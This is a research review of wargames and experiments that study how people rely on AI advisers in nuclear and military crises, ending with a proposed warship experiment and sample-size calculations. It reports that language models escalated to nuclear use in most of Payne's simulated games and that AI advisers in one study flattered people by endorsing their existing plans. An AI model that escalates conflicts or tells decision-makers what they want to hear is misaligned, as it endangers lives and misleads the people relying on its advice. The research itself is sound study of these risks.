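Virtual reality could bring an experiment closer to the stress of a real crisis. Sharon Weiner and Moritz Kütt built a simulation called The Nuclear Biscuit, in which participants play a US president who learns that nuclear missiles are approaching. They have 15 minutes to choose a response, and the retaliatory options would kill between 5 and 45 million people, according to *15 Minutes to Save the World* from IFSH, the Hamburg peace research institute where Kütt works. A New York Times report quoted by Princeton's Program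 on Science and Global Security describes a "head-spinning flow of data" during the simulation.

Between September and December 2021, Weiner and Kütt tested it on Princeton students and policy professionals in Washington. Virtual Uncle's *You have full control of the United States' arsenal of nuclear weaponry* quotes Kütt as saying most people chose an escalatory option and very few decided not to respond. Weiner said participants wished they knew more but felt they had to decide anyway. The researchers concluded that a president might not decide as rationally as US nuclear policy assumes.

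The simulation in *Nuclear Biscuit* (Weiner and Kütt, 2025) puts people under a deadline, stress and overload at once, so readers can't tell from a high rate of escalation which of them matters. Weiner and Kütt didn't design it to measure reliance on AI, but their method would still be useful for that because they recorded the final choice and also archived transcripts of what participants did and of interviews afterwards. If the simulation included an AI adviser, similar records could help show whether people checked its warning, never noticed it, or noticed it and chose to ignore it.

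Researchers could vary time, the amount of information, and stress separately. They could give some participants 15 minutes and others an hour with the same reports, or keep the deadline fixed and change the number of reports. Alarms and shouting could add stress without adding information. The results would matter to designers of warning systems, because a shorter briefing might help a president who is overloaded with information but do little for one who is frightened.

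## Has any wargame measured reliance on AI advice yet?

No published crisis wargame appears to have measured reliance on an AI adviser. Several games have involved AI, but they varied something else or had no suitable comparison group.

The undergraduate thesis on a false nuclear alarm came close, because it randomly assigned some participants to receive AI advice. But participants made their choices alone, without discussing them in a team, so the study was more like a survey experiment than a wargame.

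### Knowing about a rival's AI

In early 2023, the research institute CSIS ran a game for 29 people with at least ten years of national security experience. They played the leaders of Green State, whose ally was in a territorial dispute with Purple State. Both Green and Purple had nuclear weapons. The organisers had scripted Purple State to escalate in each of three rounds, whatever the players did.

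CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* randomly divided players into two groups whose briefings differed only in one intelligence estimate. One group learned how capable Purple State's AI was. The other knew that Purple State used AI in its military and government, but not how much or for what.

In the first round, each player chose three responses from a menu of 24 diplomatic, economic, military and information measures. The two groups chose similar kinds of measures, and the measures didn't differ significantly in how forceful they were. The groups also didn't differ significantly in which parts of Purple State's military network they attacked later, or in how likely they thought nuclear escalation was. The only significant difference came in the third round, after Purple State had launched large conventional strikes. Players who didn't know how capable its AI was chose a more aggressive conventional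 response.

The game couldn't test whether AI is inherently escalatory, because both groups faced a rival with AI. CSIS still takes the similar choices in the first round as evidence that it isn't, though it suggests that later games include a rival without AI. The players also discussed the crisis in their groups, so one persuasive person could have influenced the rest of the group. Both the similarities and the third-round difference are therefore less certain than if 29 people had decided independently.

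In the first round, players who knew the capabilities of Purple State's AI talked mainly about how to communicate clearly with the state's human leaders, and less about AI. Some players worried that Purple State's warning systems would mistake extra surveillance for deliberate escalation. In the second round, some players who didn't know the AI's capabilities thought that cutting Purple State's communications could leave its AI giving advice based on old information. These ideas are useful for later research, but they concern the enemy's reliance on AI, not the players' own.

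### Trusting an AI weapon

In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) gave players an AI system, but it was a weapon rather than an adviser. The players were 214 national security experts in 48 teams (the abstract published in October 2024 mentions only the first 107). Each team played senior officials advising the US president in a fictional crisis near Taiwan in 2026. Chinese militia boats were crowding an American carrier group and had fired at one of its helicopters. The group's commander wanted permission to use a new AI defence system, which could identify threats and either fire by itself or leave that decision to a person.

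The researchers randomly varied the system's accuracy at assessing threats in tests (70 to 85 per cent or 95 to 99 per cent) and its crew's training (basic or thorough). Teams then recommended rules of engagement. They could let the AI choose targets and fire, let it choose targets while a person decided whether to fire, or leave both decisions to people. They could also tell the ships to hold fire unless attacked, or until the president approved.

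Neither the system's accuracy nor the crew's training had a detectable effect on the rules that teams recommended. This is worrying if it means that experts would give a system that is wrong up to 30 per cent of the time the same authority as one that is wrong at most 5 per cent. But with only about 24 teams at each level of accuracy, a difference of 20 percentage points could easily have gone undetected. Some teams may also have had firm views about whether a machine should ever fire by itself, which no test result would change.

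In the second move, teams learned that the president had switched the system on, regardless of what they had recommended, and that it had fired on the militia boats and killed Chinese crew members. The researchers then randomly varied China's response. China either claimed control of the sea and air around Taiwan, or protested and announced exercises but withdrew its boats. China's response did affect what teams chose next, so the players were paying attention to at least some of the facts that varied.

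Letting an AI choose targets while a person decides whether to fire is similar to taking its advice. However, the teams only set the rules and never saw a particular recommendation they could accept or override. Like the teams in the International Crisis Wargame that automated nuclear retaliation, they delegated in advance. Someone could approve an AI targeting system and still reject many of the targets it suggests.

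### An AI council alongside a human one

In December 2023, George Mason University's National Security Institute adapted the Stanford scenario behind Lamparth and colleagues' game. *Artificial Instinct* describes the resulting game (Jaffer and Jones, 2024). A council of human players and a council simulated by OpenAI's GPT-4 separately advised on the same crisis. Institute staff played China and responded to each council in turn.

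The human council threatened force, launched cyber attacks and sent escorts with ships through the Taiwan Strait. The AI council recommended more diplomacy and mostly defensive measures. China eventually backed down against the human council, but attacked two Taiwanese-held island groups, Kinmen and Matsu, against the AI council. Jaffer and Jones think the AI council's caution encouraged the attack. However, the people playing China were Americans who had overheard some of the human council's discussions, and each council played only once.

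The AI council also suggested things that the human players had not considered, such as plans for evacuating civilians and countering Chinese propaganda. The players said afterwards that if an AI assistant had suggested these during the game, they would probably have considered them and often adopted them. This is the game's most relevant finding for AI advice, but it is only what the players expected they would do. It is easier to agree after a game that a list contains good ideas than to find those ideas in a long list of recommendations during a crisis. GPT-4 also ignored some of the questions it was asked, which might have discouraged the players from using it.

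The institute later tried AI as an opponent. In November 2025, NATO defence attachés played an Arctic crisis against an AI-run Russia, as described in the National Security Institute's *Playing the Adversary* (2026). The game was meant to test whether the AI was believable in that role, so it did not test how the attachés would use its advice.

### The US Air Force's planning trials

The US Air Force has come closer to studying people and AI advisers working together. In 2025 it held three trials in Las Vegas called Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. Software developers watched military crews plan parts of an air battle, then built AI tools to help the crews.

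In the second trial, the tools recommended which weapon to use against a target. The organisers compared how quickly crews worked with and without AI, and the number and quality of the options they produced. According to the Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025), the software made recommendations in under ten seconds and produced 30 times as many options as crews working alone, with about the same accuracy.

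The third trial, with American, British and Canadian personnel, involved more complicated plans that had to account for fuel, timing, routes and risk. In *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, an Air Force account, Henley reports that AI tools produced plans in under a minute, and that 97 per cent of the best tool's plans were viable. People typically took about 19 minutes, and 48 per cent of their plans were viable.

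These figures may overstate the AI's advantage in normal work, because they compare the best tool with typical human performance. Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026) adds that Air Force training does not usually cover this kind of scenario. Even so, a tool that produces mostly sound plans in a minute would be very useful to a commander, who would often be right to follow it.

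Neither Air Force account gives the share of recommendations that crews followed or overrode. Henley quotes an officer who began as a sceptic and came to trust the tools because their plans were "about 80% solutions" that people could improve. That suggests the officer edited the plans rather than simply approving them, but it is one person's experience. The Air Force Research Laboratory collected data on the crews' workload and teamwork in the second trial. If it also kept the AI's recommendations and the crews' final choices, it could calculate how often the two matched. To measure reliance, it would also need to know what the crews would have chosen without the AI.

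Such exercises usually measure speed. Small Wars Journal describes one in November 2025 in which two groups of officer-students used AI to help test their plans for a Pacific campaign. Together they completed nine turns in under three hours, while no team without AI completed more than two. The extra turns could have helped them find more weaknesses in their plans, or they could have come from spending less time checking each turn.

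### Games with a working AI adviser

Two smaller experiments did put people in competitive games with AI advisers, one about a naval battle and the other the board game Diplomacy.

In *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback*, Parakh and Feigh (2026) had 26 video-game players command a small naval force. Each player had five aircraft to divide between defending their own carrier and attacking the enemy's. Once a minute, one AI adviser recommended how many aircraft to send on defence, and another recommended how many to send on attack. Players had 30 seconds to decide.

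The defensive adviser tended to send aircraft out too early and in large groups. Players did better when they overrode it and sent the aircraft later, a few at a time. But after losing, many players kept roughly the same defence and delayed their attacks instead, which made less difference to the score. They noticed that something was wrong but didn't work out which advice to reject. A real commander could make the same mistake, especially if several systems contribute to a decision and its results appear hours later.

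Parakh and Feigh recorded both the advice and the players' choices, but they analyzed how players changed strategy between games. Every player received advice, so the study can't show what players would have done without it. They used well-trained AI in the medium and hard games and poorly trained AI in the easy ones, which makes it difficult to separate the effect of bad advice from the effect of an easier opponent.

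Gu, Wongkamjan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalized Help for Optimizing Low-Skilled Users' Strategy*, randomly varied access to an AI adviser in Diplomacy, a game in which seven great powers negotiate, make secret plans and then move at the same time. The adviser was based on Cicero, an AI that plays the game better than most people. Over 12 games with 41 human players, the researchers randomly decided each turn whether a player would get suggested moves, suggested messages to other players, both or neither.

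Players new to Diplomacy accepted 32.6 per cent of the moves Cicero suggested, and experienced players accepted 6.4 per cent. Players gained slightly more points on turns with advice. The experienced players' low rate may reflect algorithm aversion, since Cicero itself won eight of the 12 games, but it may also reflect suggestions that didn't suit their plans. For example, Cicero might recommend attacking a country that the player wanted as an ally.

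The beginners' agreement with the AI is also a poor measure of their reliance on it. About 80 per cent of the moves they had in mind at the start of a turn already matched the AI's suggestions, presumably because many good moves in Diplomacy are obvious. This share fell slightly by the end of the turn.

Gu and colleagues could get a better measure by working out what the AI would have suggested on the turns without advice and checking how often players made those moves anyway. If players matched the AI's moves 70 per cent of the time with advice and 60 per cent without it, the advice would have raised agreement by 10 percentage points. The comparison would still be imperfect because players might remember advice from earlier turns, and advice to one player can affect what everyone else does.

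Like a crisis wargame, the board game Diplomacy involves bluffing, alliances and human opponents. But its players know the rules and what counts as winning, and they can learn from experience how good the AI is. A president in a nuclear crisis would have none of these advantages. So the study is good evidence that researchers can randomly assign an AI adviser in a long strategic game, but weaker evidence of how leaders would respond to one.

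Randomly assigning access to AI doesn't always randomize its use. In the negotiation games in *Choose Your Agent* (2026), all players had some kind of AI help available and decided for themselves whether to use it. The comparison without AI came from an earlier study. The AI took about 10.5 seconds to respond, or 18 per cent of the time players had to decide, which could discourage players in a hurry from consulting it.

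Rautenbach plans to study AI advice in nuclear crises directly. The European Leadership Network's profile, *Peter Rautenbach*, describes doctoral research at the University of Leicester that uses experimental wargames to examine how AI decision support affects people's choices. In 2025, Rautenbach argued for games simple enough to play dozens or hundreds of times that vary whether players have such support. Such games would fill the gap, but no results appear to be public yet.

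### What can games between language models show?

The best-known wargames involving AI have no human players. In January 2024, Rivera and colleagues published simulations in which language models such as GPT-4 and Claude 2 ran rival countries, and found that the models tended to escalate. Payne's *AI Arms and Influence*, published in February 2026, describes 21 games in which GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games.

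On each turn in Payne's games, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced what it intended to do and then secretly chose an action. The 30 possible actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The models never chose any of the eight that involved a concession. All-out nuclear war happened three times, although in two cases the simulation had randomly made a model's chosen action more extreme, to represent an accident.

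GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. The games with deadlines also had different scenarios, so Payne can't be sure that the deadline alone caused the difference. If it did, an AI adviser that seemed cautious in tests without a deadline might recommend escalation when a leader had the least time to question it.

These results matter because armed forces could use similar models as advisers. But the number of strikes that follow from AI advice depends on two things: what the AI recommends and how people respond. Let r be the share of crises in which the AI recommends a strike. Let s₁ be the share of leaders who strike when it recommends striking, and s₀ the share who strike when it recommends waiting. Then:

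share of leaders who strike = r × s₁ + (1 − r) × s₀

In an earlier invented example, 60 per cent of teams struck when the AI advised them to, and 30 per cent struck when it advised them to wait. If the AI recommended a strike in half of all crises, 45 per cent of teams would strike. If it did so in 95 per cent of crises, about 59 per cent would. But if teams struck 40 per cent of the time whatever the AI advised, its recommendations would make no difference. Games between models can help estimate how often the AI recommends a strike (r), but measuring how often teams strike when advised to strike (s₁) or to wait (s₀) requires human players.

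The games are limited even as evidence about r. Payne's models played leaders trying to beat each other, and a model might be more careful when giving advice. All three companies have since released newer models, which may behave differently.

A model's recommendations also depend heavily on how researchers set up the game. League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, had AI players run two nuclear-armed countries with a border dispute. The countries avoided war, even after one of them received new tactical nuclear weapons. They used nuclear weapons only when League and Dawson told one side to settle the dispute on its own terms. Each version had just a few runs, so these results are suggestive at best. League and Dawson's players could also write any move, while Payne's chose from a list.

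*Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) reports that its interventions greatly reduced both escalation and the variation in models' answers. In the George Mason game, GPT-4 was more cautious than the human players. Whether AI advisers would be aggressive therefore depends on the model, its instructions and the situation.

*I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026) suggests that the training text may be partly responsible. Public writing on nuclear strategy covers threats and resolve much more than accepting defeat or ending a war early. Governments also publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on being believed. This explanation is reasonable, but League and Dawson's results suggest that the goals in a game may matter too. They propose a few hundred runs with a single model to separate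 the effects of its goals from the effects of how it chooses moves.

### Could language models replace human players?

Some researchers would like to use language models in place of human players. The International Crisis Wargame needed more than two years to collect plans from 115 teams, while League and Dawson say that AI players could complete hundreds of games in hours. Researchers could also give every AI player the same background and information.

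Lamparth and colleagues tested this idea most directly. They ran the same Taiwan crisis with human teams and with teams of experts simulated by GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The table shows which of the three facts they varied affected each group's decisions, and how many of the 21 actions the simulated teams chose about as often as the human teams did.

| Teams | AI weapon's accuracy | Crew training | China's response | Actions similar to humans |
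|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | No effect | No effect | Effect | – |
| GPT-3.5 | No effect | Effect | Effect | 16 of 21 |
| GPT-4 | No effect | No effect | Effect | 10 of 21 |
| GPT-4o | No effect | No effect | Effect | 9 of 21 |

GPT-4 and GPT-4o matched the human pattern in all three cases, but in two of them nobody responded to the treatment, the same problem that Guntermann and Lenz found in comparisons of elites and the public. Only the treatment that varied China's response tested whether the models would change their behaviour when people did. They did, but the test was easy, because almost anyone would respond differently to a country taking control of Taiwan's airspace than to one withdrawing its boats.

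The models were less like people in their individual choices. All three were more likely than the human teams to tell ships to hold fire unless attacked. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more likely to let the AI weapon choose targets while a person decided whether to fire. A researcher who used these two models in place of people would have overestimated how readily experts let an AI choose targets. GPT-4o was the most capable of the three but matched people on the fewest actions, so more capable models won't necessarily be better substitutes for people.

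Small changes to the models' instructions also had odd effects. The human players' briefing listed the president's priorities in order: protect American lives, limit damage to the ships and avoid escalating the crisis. Adding these priorities to the models' instructions made GPT-3.5's teams 17 percentage points more likely to fire at Chinese vessels, and made GPT-4 less likely to choose two of the options for holding fire.

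The models' decisions also depended on whether they first wrote out a discussion between the players. Longer discussions generally made them more aggressive, and they chose more actions in total. For GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, this brought their aggressiveness closer to that of the human teams but moved the number of actions further away. Adjusting the instructions to make models behave more like people on one measure may therefore make them behave less like people on another.

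The discussions were not very lifelike. Simulated players mostly made one short statement each and agreed with one another, even when instructed to disagree more. Lamparth and colleagues call this a "farcical harmony". They also described every member of a team as a strict pacifist, or every member as an aggressive sociopath, and found no significant difference in the team's decisions, though real pacifists would presumably be less willing to fire than real sociopaths.

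These models date from 2023 and 2024, and the researchers expected newer ones to write better discussions. Even a much better model might have trouble imitating human quirks. Cohen (2026), in *Don’t Hold Your Breath on AI-Driven Wargaming*, points out that human players hold grudges, have favourites and forget things. It is hard to tell a model how to forget like a person, because nobody knows exactly what people will forget in a crisis. Cohen doubts that language models will ever play these games as professionals do. That prediction is too confident given how quickly models have improved, but researchers who want to use models as players should have to show that the models reproduce this behaviour.

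The NATO game provides some support for Cohen's concern. The AI playing Russia put realistic pressure on the attachés through economic coercion and covert operations. But the National Security Institute found it much weaker at imitating a leader's psychology and the volatile decisions one person's character can produce.

League and Dawson reply that human players are hardly an ideal standard, because their backgrounds and moods vary and no experiment can control for everything. This is a fair criticism of small wargames. But differences between people tend to average out as more of them play, while a model's biases remain because every copy shares them. Running the model a thousand times shows precisely how that model behaves, which may still be a poor guide to how people behave. In League and Dawson's Napoleonic games, an AI-run France invaded Russia in 1812 every time, whatever had happened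 earlier. The model was apparently repeating history instead of responding to the situation.

Panda and Reddie object to treating games between models as evidence about human decisions, and League and Dawson agree that such games are mostly evidence about the models. The two pairs disagree about whether these games should count as wargames. League and Dawson think they should, because future decisions may come from people and AI systems working together. They add that researchers will need to study how far such teams adopt the AI's answers, which is the question of reliance.

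Language models that stand in for human players are especially unsuitable for measuring reliance on AI advice. If one model advises another, the second may accept the advice because both were trained on similar text and respond to the same arguments. A human commander might distrust the adviser, misread its advice, or follow it because a superior officer is watching. Researchers would need data on how often people react in these ways before they could make a model imitate them accurately.

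Models could still make that data cheaper to collect. Panda and Reddie suggest using models to write scenarios, check the scenarios for contradictions and prepare answers to questions players might ask. After a game, models could search transcripts for moments when a team's stated reasons didn't match its decision. In a game with an AI adviser, this could help researchers find cases where a team said it had checked the advice but had never opened the evidence.

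## How should a wargame that measures reliance on AI advice be designed?

The hypothetical warship game from earlier can be extended into a full design. Each team commands a ship in a tense strait and decides whether to fire at approaching aircraft. To measure reliance, the organisers script the advice, vary who seems to have written it, and give some teams no advice. They also need far more teams than most wargames have had.

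### The crisis and the advice

Each team has three players, who act as a warship's captain, tactical officer and intelligence officer. Their ship is escorting merchant vessels through a strait that an invented country has threatened to close. In each of six rounds, an unidentified aircraft approaches and the team must fire or hold fire. Giving teams only two options reduces the number of games needed, a trade-off that Reddie and colleagues describe.

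The opponent follows a script. After each decision, the team reads one of two prepared reports, depending on whether it fired. A team that shoots down an attacker learns that the convoy is safe, and a team that shoots down an airliner learns how many people died. The next aircraft is the same either way, so every team faces the same six problems even though its choices have consequences.

The organisers randomly assign a third of the teams to get written assessments from "the ship's AI system", a third to get them from "the intelligence analyst ashore", and a third to get none. The AI and analyst assessments use the same words and arrive at the same moment. The briefing says the adviser was right in about five of six past cases, which matches its record in the game.

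| Round | Aircraft | Advice | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Harmless | Hold fire | Introduce the adviser |
| 2 | Hostile | Fire | Show that it can spot an attack |
| 3 | Hostile, but looks harmless | Fire | See whether teams accept surprising good advice |
| 4 | Harmless | Hold fire | Extend its good record |
| 5 | Harmless airliner | Fire (wrong) | See whether teams catch bad advice |
| 6 | Hostile | Fire | See whether teams still use good advice after a mistake |

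Round three is needed to identify teams that ignore all advice, because they would look wise in round five, when the advice is wrong. Round six is included so that the wrong advice doesn't come in the final round, when players might take risks because nothing follows. The organisers don't tell players how many rounds there will be.

The advice in round five should be wrong given the evidence on the ship, not just turn out badly. The ship's files include a flight schedule and a transponder signal that together point to an airliner, so a team that opens both has good reason to hold fire. The organisers should first test this round on people without an adviser. If most of them fire anyway, bad advice can't raise the error rate much.

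Every team gets a mix of 3-minute and 15-minute deadlines in the first four rounds. In round five, the organisers randomly give half the teams in each condition 3 minutes and the other half 15. If some teams were rushed throughout, they would reach round five with a different experience of the adviser, and the organisers couldn't tell whether that experience or the round-five deadline had changed their decisions.

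Teams play in separate rooms without their phones, so that those in the no-advice condition can't consult a chatbot. Each session should include all the conditions. If everyone in a session had the same deadline, the effects of an unusually tired class could be mistaken for the effects of time pressure.

The organisers should also wait until a team is complete before assigning it to a condition. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) compared human and AI advisers in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* They moved participants to the AI condition if no human partner was available within three minutes. These participants made up 66 of the 141 people in that condition. Leaving them out didn't change the main results, but spare players would have avoided the problem.

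### What to record

Each round opens with a one-line radar alert. Before anyone speaks, each player privately estimates the chance that the aircraft is hostile and says whether they would fire. The clock then starts, and the full files and the advice appear together. The researchers thus get each player's first opinion without making the team commit before it sees the advice.

Some experiments ask teams for an answer before showing them AI advice. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026), trivia teams agreed on an answer, saw suggestions from two AI systems, and then gave a final answer. Researchers can then see directly when a team changes its mind, but committing to an answer first could make the team less willing to change it.

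While the team talks, the software records the conversation and which files each player opens. The captain then enters a single decision for the team. Before learning the outcome, each player again privately gives a probability, a preferred action and a confidence rating. These answers can reveal a player who gave in to the others, or a change in confidence that the team's decision doesn't show.

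Teams without an adviser answer all the same questions as teams with one, including what their first preference is, because adjusting for first preferences can make an effect much easier to detect. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) asked people how they would split a possible £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity. Their published statistics imply that first preferences explained about 69 per cent of the variation in final donations among people who received advice. But they didn't ask the no-advice group for a first preference, so they couldn't make this adjustment when comparing that group with the others. The adjustment would probably help less with a team's choice between firing and holding fire.

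The main result is the share of teams that fire in round five with an AI adviser, minus the share that fire without one. The researchers should publish this choice of main result before the first game. Otherwise, with six rounds and dozens of measures, they could find a difference that looks significant only by chance.

### Did the players notice, and what do they learn afterwards?

After the last round, players answer a few questions alone. They first say what they think the study was about, then who wrote the advice, whether it was ever wrong, and how rushed they felt in round five. Asking about the adviser any earlier would draw attention to it.

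Players may remember their adviser's label without believing it. Maier and colleagues truthfully told everyone that the study involved no deception, yet only 64 per cent of the people advised by a human believed their adviser was human. Everyone with an AI adviser recognised it as an AI. In Jones and colleagues' experiment, which didn't identify the adviser, 53 per cent of the people talking to a human thought they were talking to an AI.

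Such doubts can hide a real difference between human and AI advisers. Suppose teams would follow an analyst 20 percentage points more often than an AI, but 36 per cent of the teams with an analyst think they are dealing with a machine and act accordingly. The measured gap would be only 0.64 × 20, or about 13 points. A short video introducing the analyst might reduce these doubts. Removing the doubters from the data would be risky, because they may be more suspicious in general, and removing them from only one condition would undo the random assignment. The main analysis should keep every team in the condition it was assigned to.

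The debriefing has to explain the deception. Jones and colleagues' consent form warned participants that the study involved some deception, and participants received the correct answers to all the questions at the end. In the warship game, the organisers should explain that they wrote the advice themselves and deliberately made it wrong in round five. They should collect players' written accounts of the decision first, since players may remember their reasons differently once they know the answer.

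Military players need extra protection. Organisers should promise not to give individual results to commanding officers, and let players withdraw their data. They should also explain that one planted error doesn't show how reliable real systems are. Otherwise, the experiment itself might make players distrust AI.

### A scripted adviser or a live one?

The script gives every team the same advice, but a real adviser might answer questions and argue back. To test how much this matters, Jones and colleagues had participants answer science and logic questions, then had an AI argue against an answer they had got right and felt very confident about. The AI persuaded 42 per cent of them to switch to the wrong answer in a live conversation, compared with 17 per cent when it sent a one-line message giving its answer.

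A scripted adviser may therefore understate the influence of a system that can hold a conversation. But the one-line message gave no reasons, so the experiment can't separate the effect of conversation from the effect of being given reasons. The warship adviser gives written reasons, so it would probably be more persuasive than the one-line message.

Live models create several problems for an experiment:

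- **They may change their advice.** Jones and colleagues dropped six questions from a later experiment because the AI had given in to participants too often on them.
- **They tend to agree with people.** In Maier and colleagues' chats, 87 per cent of AI advisers endorsed what the person planned to do, compared with 47 per cent of human advisers. If an adviser moves towards the team's plan, agreement rises even though the team isn't relying on the advice.
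- **Tests beforehand may not predict their advice.** When Maier and colleagues asked the model to make the donation decision itself, it gave the full £97 to charity 20 times out of 20. In conversations where it suggested an amount, the average was about £37, almost the same as human advisers suggested.
- **They may disappear.** OpenAI withdrew GPT-4.5 during Jones and colleagues' research, so they used GPT-5 in their last experiment. A wargame that runs for two years could easily outlast its model, unless the researchers use one they can store themselves.

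A live AI is also hard to compare fairly with a live analyst. Maier and colleagues' AI wrote an average of 525 words per conversation, while their human advisers wrote 65. If teams followed the AI more often, it could be because its arguments were longer, not because it was an AI.

The main experiment should therefore use a script, which keeps the AI and analyst conditions identical apart from the label. A script is also realistic for systems that only display a recommendation. A second experiment could compare the scripted AI with a live one that can answer questions but must keep to the same recommendation. Researchers would then read the transcripts to check that the live AI kept to it.

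If advice always appears automatically, a wargame can't show whether players would ask for it. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) describes a forecasting game that measures seeking advice separately from using it. Advice appears automatically in one part, but in another, players have to enter a code within a time limit to get it. In the warship game, a rushed crew might follow most of the advice it is shown but never open the adviser's window to ask for any. Researchers would miss this unless some teams had to request advice.

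### What the results might look like

Suppose that 600 teams play, with 100 in each combination of adviser and deadline. These invented figures show how many fire at the airliner in round five:

| Adviser | 15 minutes | 3 minutes | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 16% | 13% |
| Analyst | 22% | 30% | 26% |
| AI | 24% | 42% | 33% |

On average, the AI's wrong advice raised the share of teams that fired by 20 percentage points, from 13 to 33 per cent. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 12 to 28 points, so the advice clearly had an effect.

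The other results are much less certain. Teams fired 7 points more often with the AI than with the analyst, but the interval runs from about −2 to 16. Reliance on the AI was 14 points with the long deadline (24 − 10) and 26 points with the short one (42 − 16). The interval for that 12-point increase runs from about −4 to 28, so even with 600 teams, the researchers couldn't be confident that the shorter deadline had made teams rely more on the AI.

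### How many teams?

Researchers usually plan for 80 per cent power, meaning that if the effect is as large as they expect, they have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it. They also usually accept a 5 per cent risk of a false positive when there is no effect. For two groups in which shares p₁ and p₂ fire, with an average of p̄, the number of teams needed in each group is approximately:

n = [1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

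The 1.96 comes from the 5 per cent risk and the 0.84 from the 80 per cent power. Detecting a difference as large as the one in the false nuclear alarm experiment (31.4 against 8.8 per cent) takes about 49 teams in each group. If the true rates were 20 and 10 per cent, detecting the difference would take about 199 in each group.

The larger figure is safer for planning because the false-alarm estimate was so uncertain. Researchers who assume the effect is 23 points could spend years on an experiment that is too small.

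Measuring whether the deadline changes reliance takes even more teams, because it requires estimating an interaction, which is the difference between the effects of advice under the two deadlines. Averaging the two effects partly cancels out their random errors, but subtracting one from the other makes the errors add up. In the invented results, the standard error was about 4 points for the average effect and 8 points for the interaction. Halving a standard error takes four times as many teams, so detecting an interaction as large as the average effect takes four times the sample.

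| What the researchers want to detect | Teams per adviser condition | Total teams | Total players |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI advice raises firing from 9% to 31% | 49 | 147 | 441 |
| AI advice raises firing from 10% to 20% | 199 | 597 | 1,791 |
| The deadline changes reliance by about 23 points | 196 | 588 | 1,764 |
| The deadline changes reliance by about 11 points | 784 | 2,352 | 7,056 |

By comparison, Schneider and colleagues needed more than two years to run the International Crisis Wargame with 115 teams. A single research group could probably manage the first row of the table, but would need partners at other institutions for the second or third. If it can't find them, it should use one deadline for everyone and measure only the effect of AI advice, because it couldn't measure all three effects well.

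By the same arithmetic, researchers with 29 players divided into two groups, as in the CSIS game about a rival's AI, could reliably detect only a very large effect, such as a jump from 30 to 80 per cent. Even that assumes the players decided independently, which they did not in the CSIS game. A game this small can suggest ideas, but it can't rule out even large effects.

### Why five teammates are not five independent people

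It is tempting to enlarge the sample by counting players instead of teams. But teammates hear the same arguments and influence each other, so their answers tend to be similar. If m is the number of players in a team and ρ is the correlation between teammates' answers, the information is equivalent to:

independent people = total players / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

With five players in each team and a correlation of 0.5, the divisor is 1 + 4 × 0.5, or 3. A game with 580 players, the number in the International Crisis Wargame, would then provide about as much information as 193 independent people.

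Ignoring this can make a chance result look like a real effect. The true standard error would be √3, or about 1.7, times the one the researchers calculated, so a result they reported as having a 5 per cent probability of arising by chance would have a probability of about 26 per cent.

The formula is also a reason to keep teams small. If the correlation stays at 0.5, 600 people in teams of three provide as much information as 300 independent people, but in teams of ten they provide only as much as 109. Smaller teams also produce more team decisions, 200 instead of 60. The warship has three players for these reasons, although a team of three can't reproduce the politics of a full cabinet.

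### Does discussion make people rely on AI more?

Letting players talk could raise or lower their reliance on AI advice. *Are Two Heads Better Than One in AI-Assisted Decision Making?* (Chiang, Lu and colleagues, 2023) compared 92 groups, designed to have three members each, with 93 individuals. Both the groups and the individuals predicted whether criminal defendants would reoffend, with help from an algorithm that some American courts have used. Groups agreed with the algorithm more often than individuals did, whether it was right or wrong. In their chats, groups sometimes used its prediction as a starting point or to settle a disagreement.

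Natali, Marconi and colleagues (2026), in *Humans in the Group, Computers in the Coop*, found the opposite with logic puzzles. Students saw answers from what seemed to be a chatbot, but the researchers had scripted it to be right nine times in a row before making mistakes. Groups gave up correct answers for the chatbot's wrong ones less often than individuals did. But only six groups and 22 individuals took part, so this is weaker evidence than Chiang and colleagues' experiment.

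The type of problem might explain the difference. Someone who has solved a logic puzzle can show the others why the AI is wrong, but nobody can prove that a defendant won't reoffend. A crisis usually has no provable answer, so it may be more like the reoffending task, although a player who finds the flight schedule in round five has something close to proof. The timing of the advice may also matter, because the students in Natali and colleagues' study answered privately before they saw any.

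Voting can also change the size of an effect. Suppose a team of five follows the majority, and advice raises each player's chance of wanting to fire from 40 to 50 per cent. If the players decide independently, the chance that the team fires rises from about 32 to 50 per cent, which is 18 points rather than 10. But if the advice raises each player's chance from 10 to 20 per cent, the team's chance rises only from about 1 to 6 per cent. Voting can therefore exaggerate the influence of advice in a divided team and understate it in a team that mostly agrees.

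Advice that supports a team's first idea can be just as influential. Gor and colleagues' trivia teams did well overall, failing to use correct AI advice in 3.9 per cent of cases and giving up a correct answer for a wrong AI suggestion in 1.7 per cent. But when one of the two AI systems agreed with a team's wrong answer, the rate of failing to use correct advice rose to 64.5 per cent. If a ship had several AI advisers, one that agreed with the captain's mistake could lead the crew to ignore a better one.

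The private answers in the warship game would show whether a team was divided before it saw the advice. Having some people play alone would show what discussion adds. Researchers could then test ways to improve the discussion. For example, *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate* (Chiang, Lu and colleagues) examined whether a language model that argues the other side helps groups use AI advice better.

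### How the other limits could bias the result

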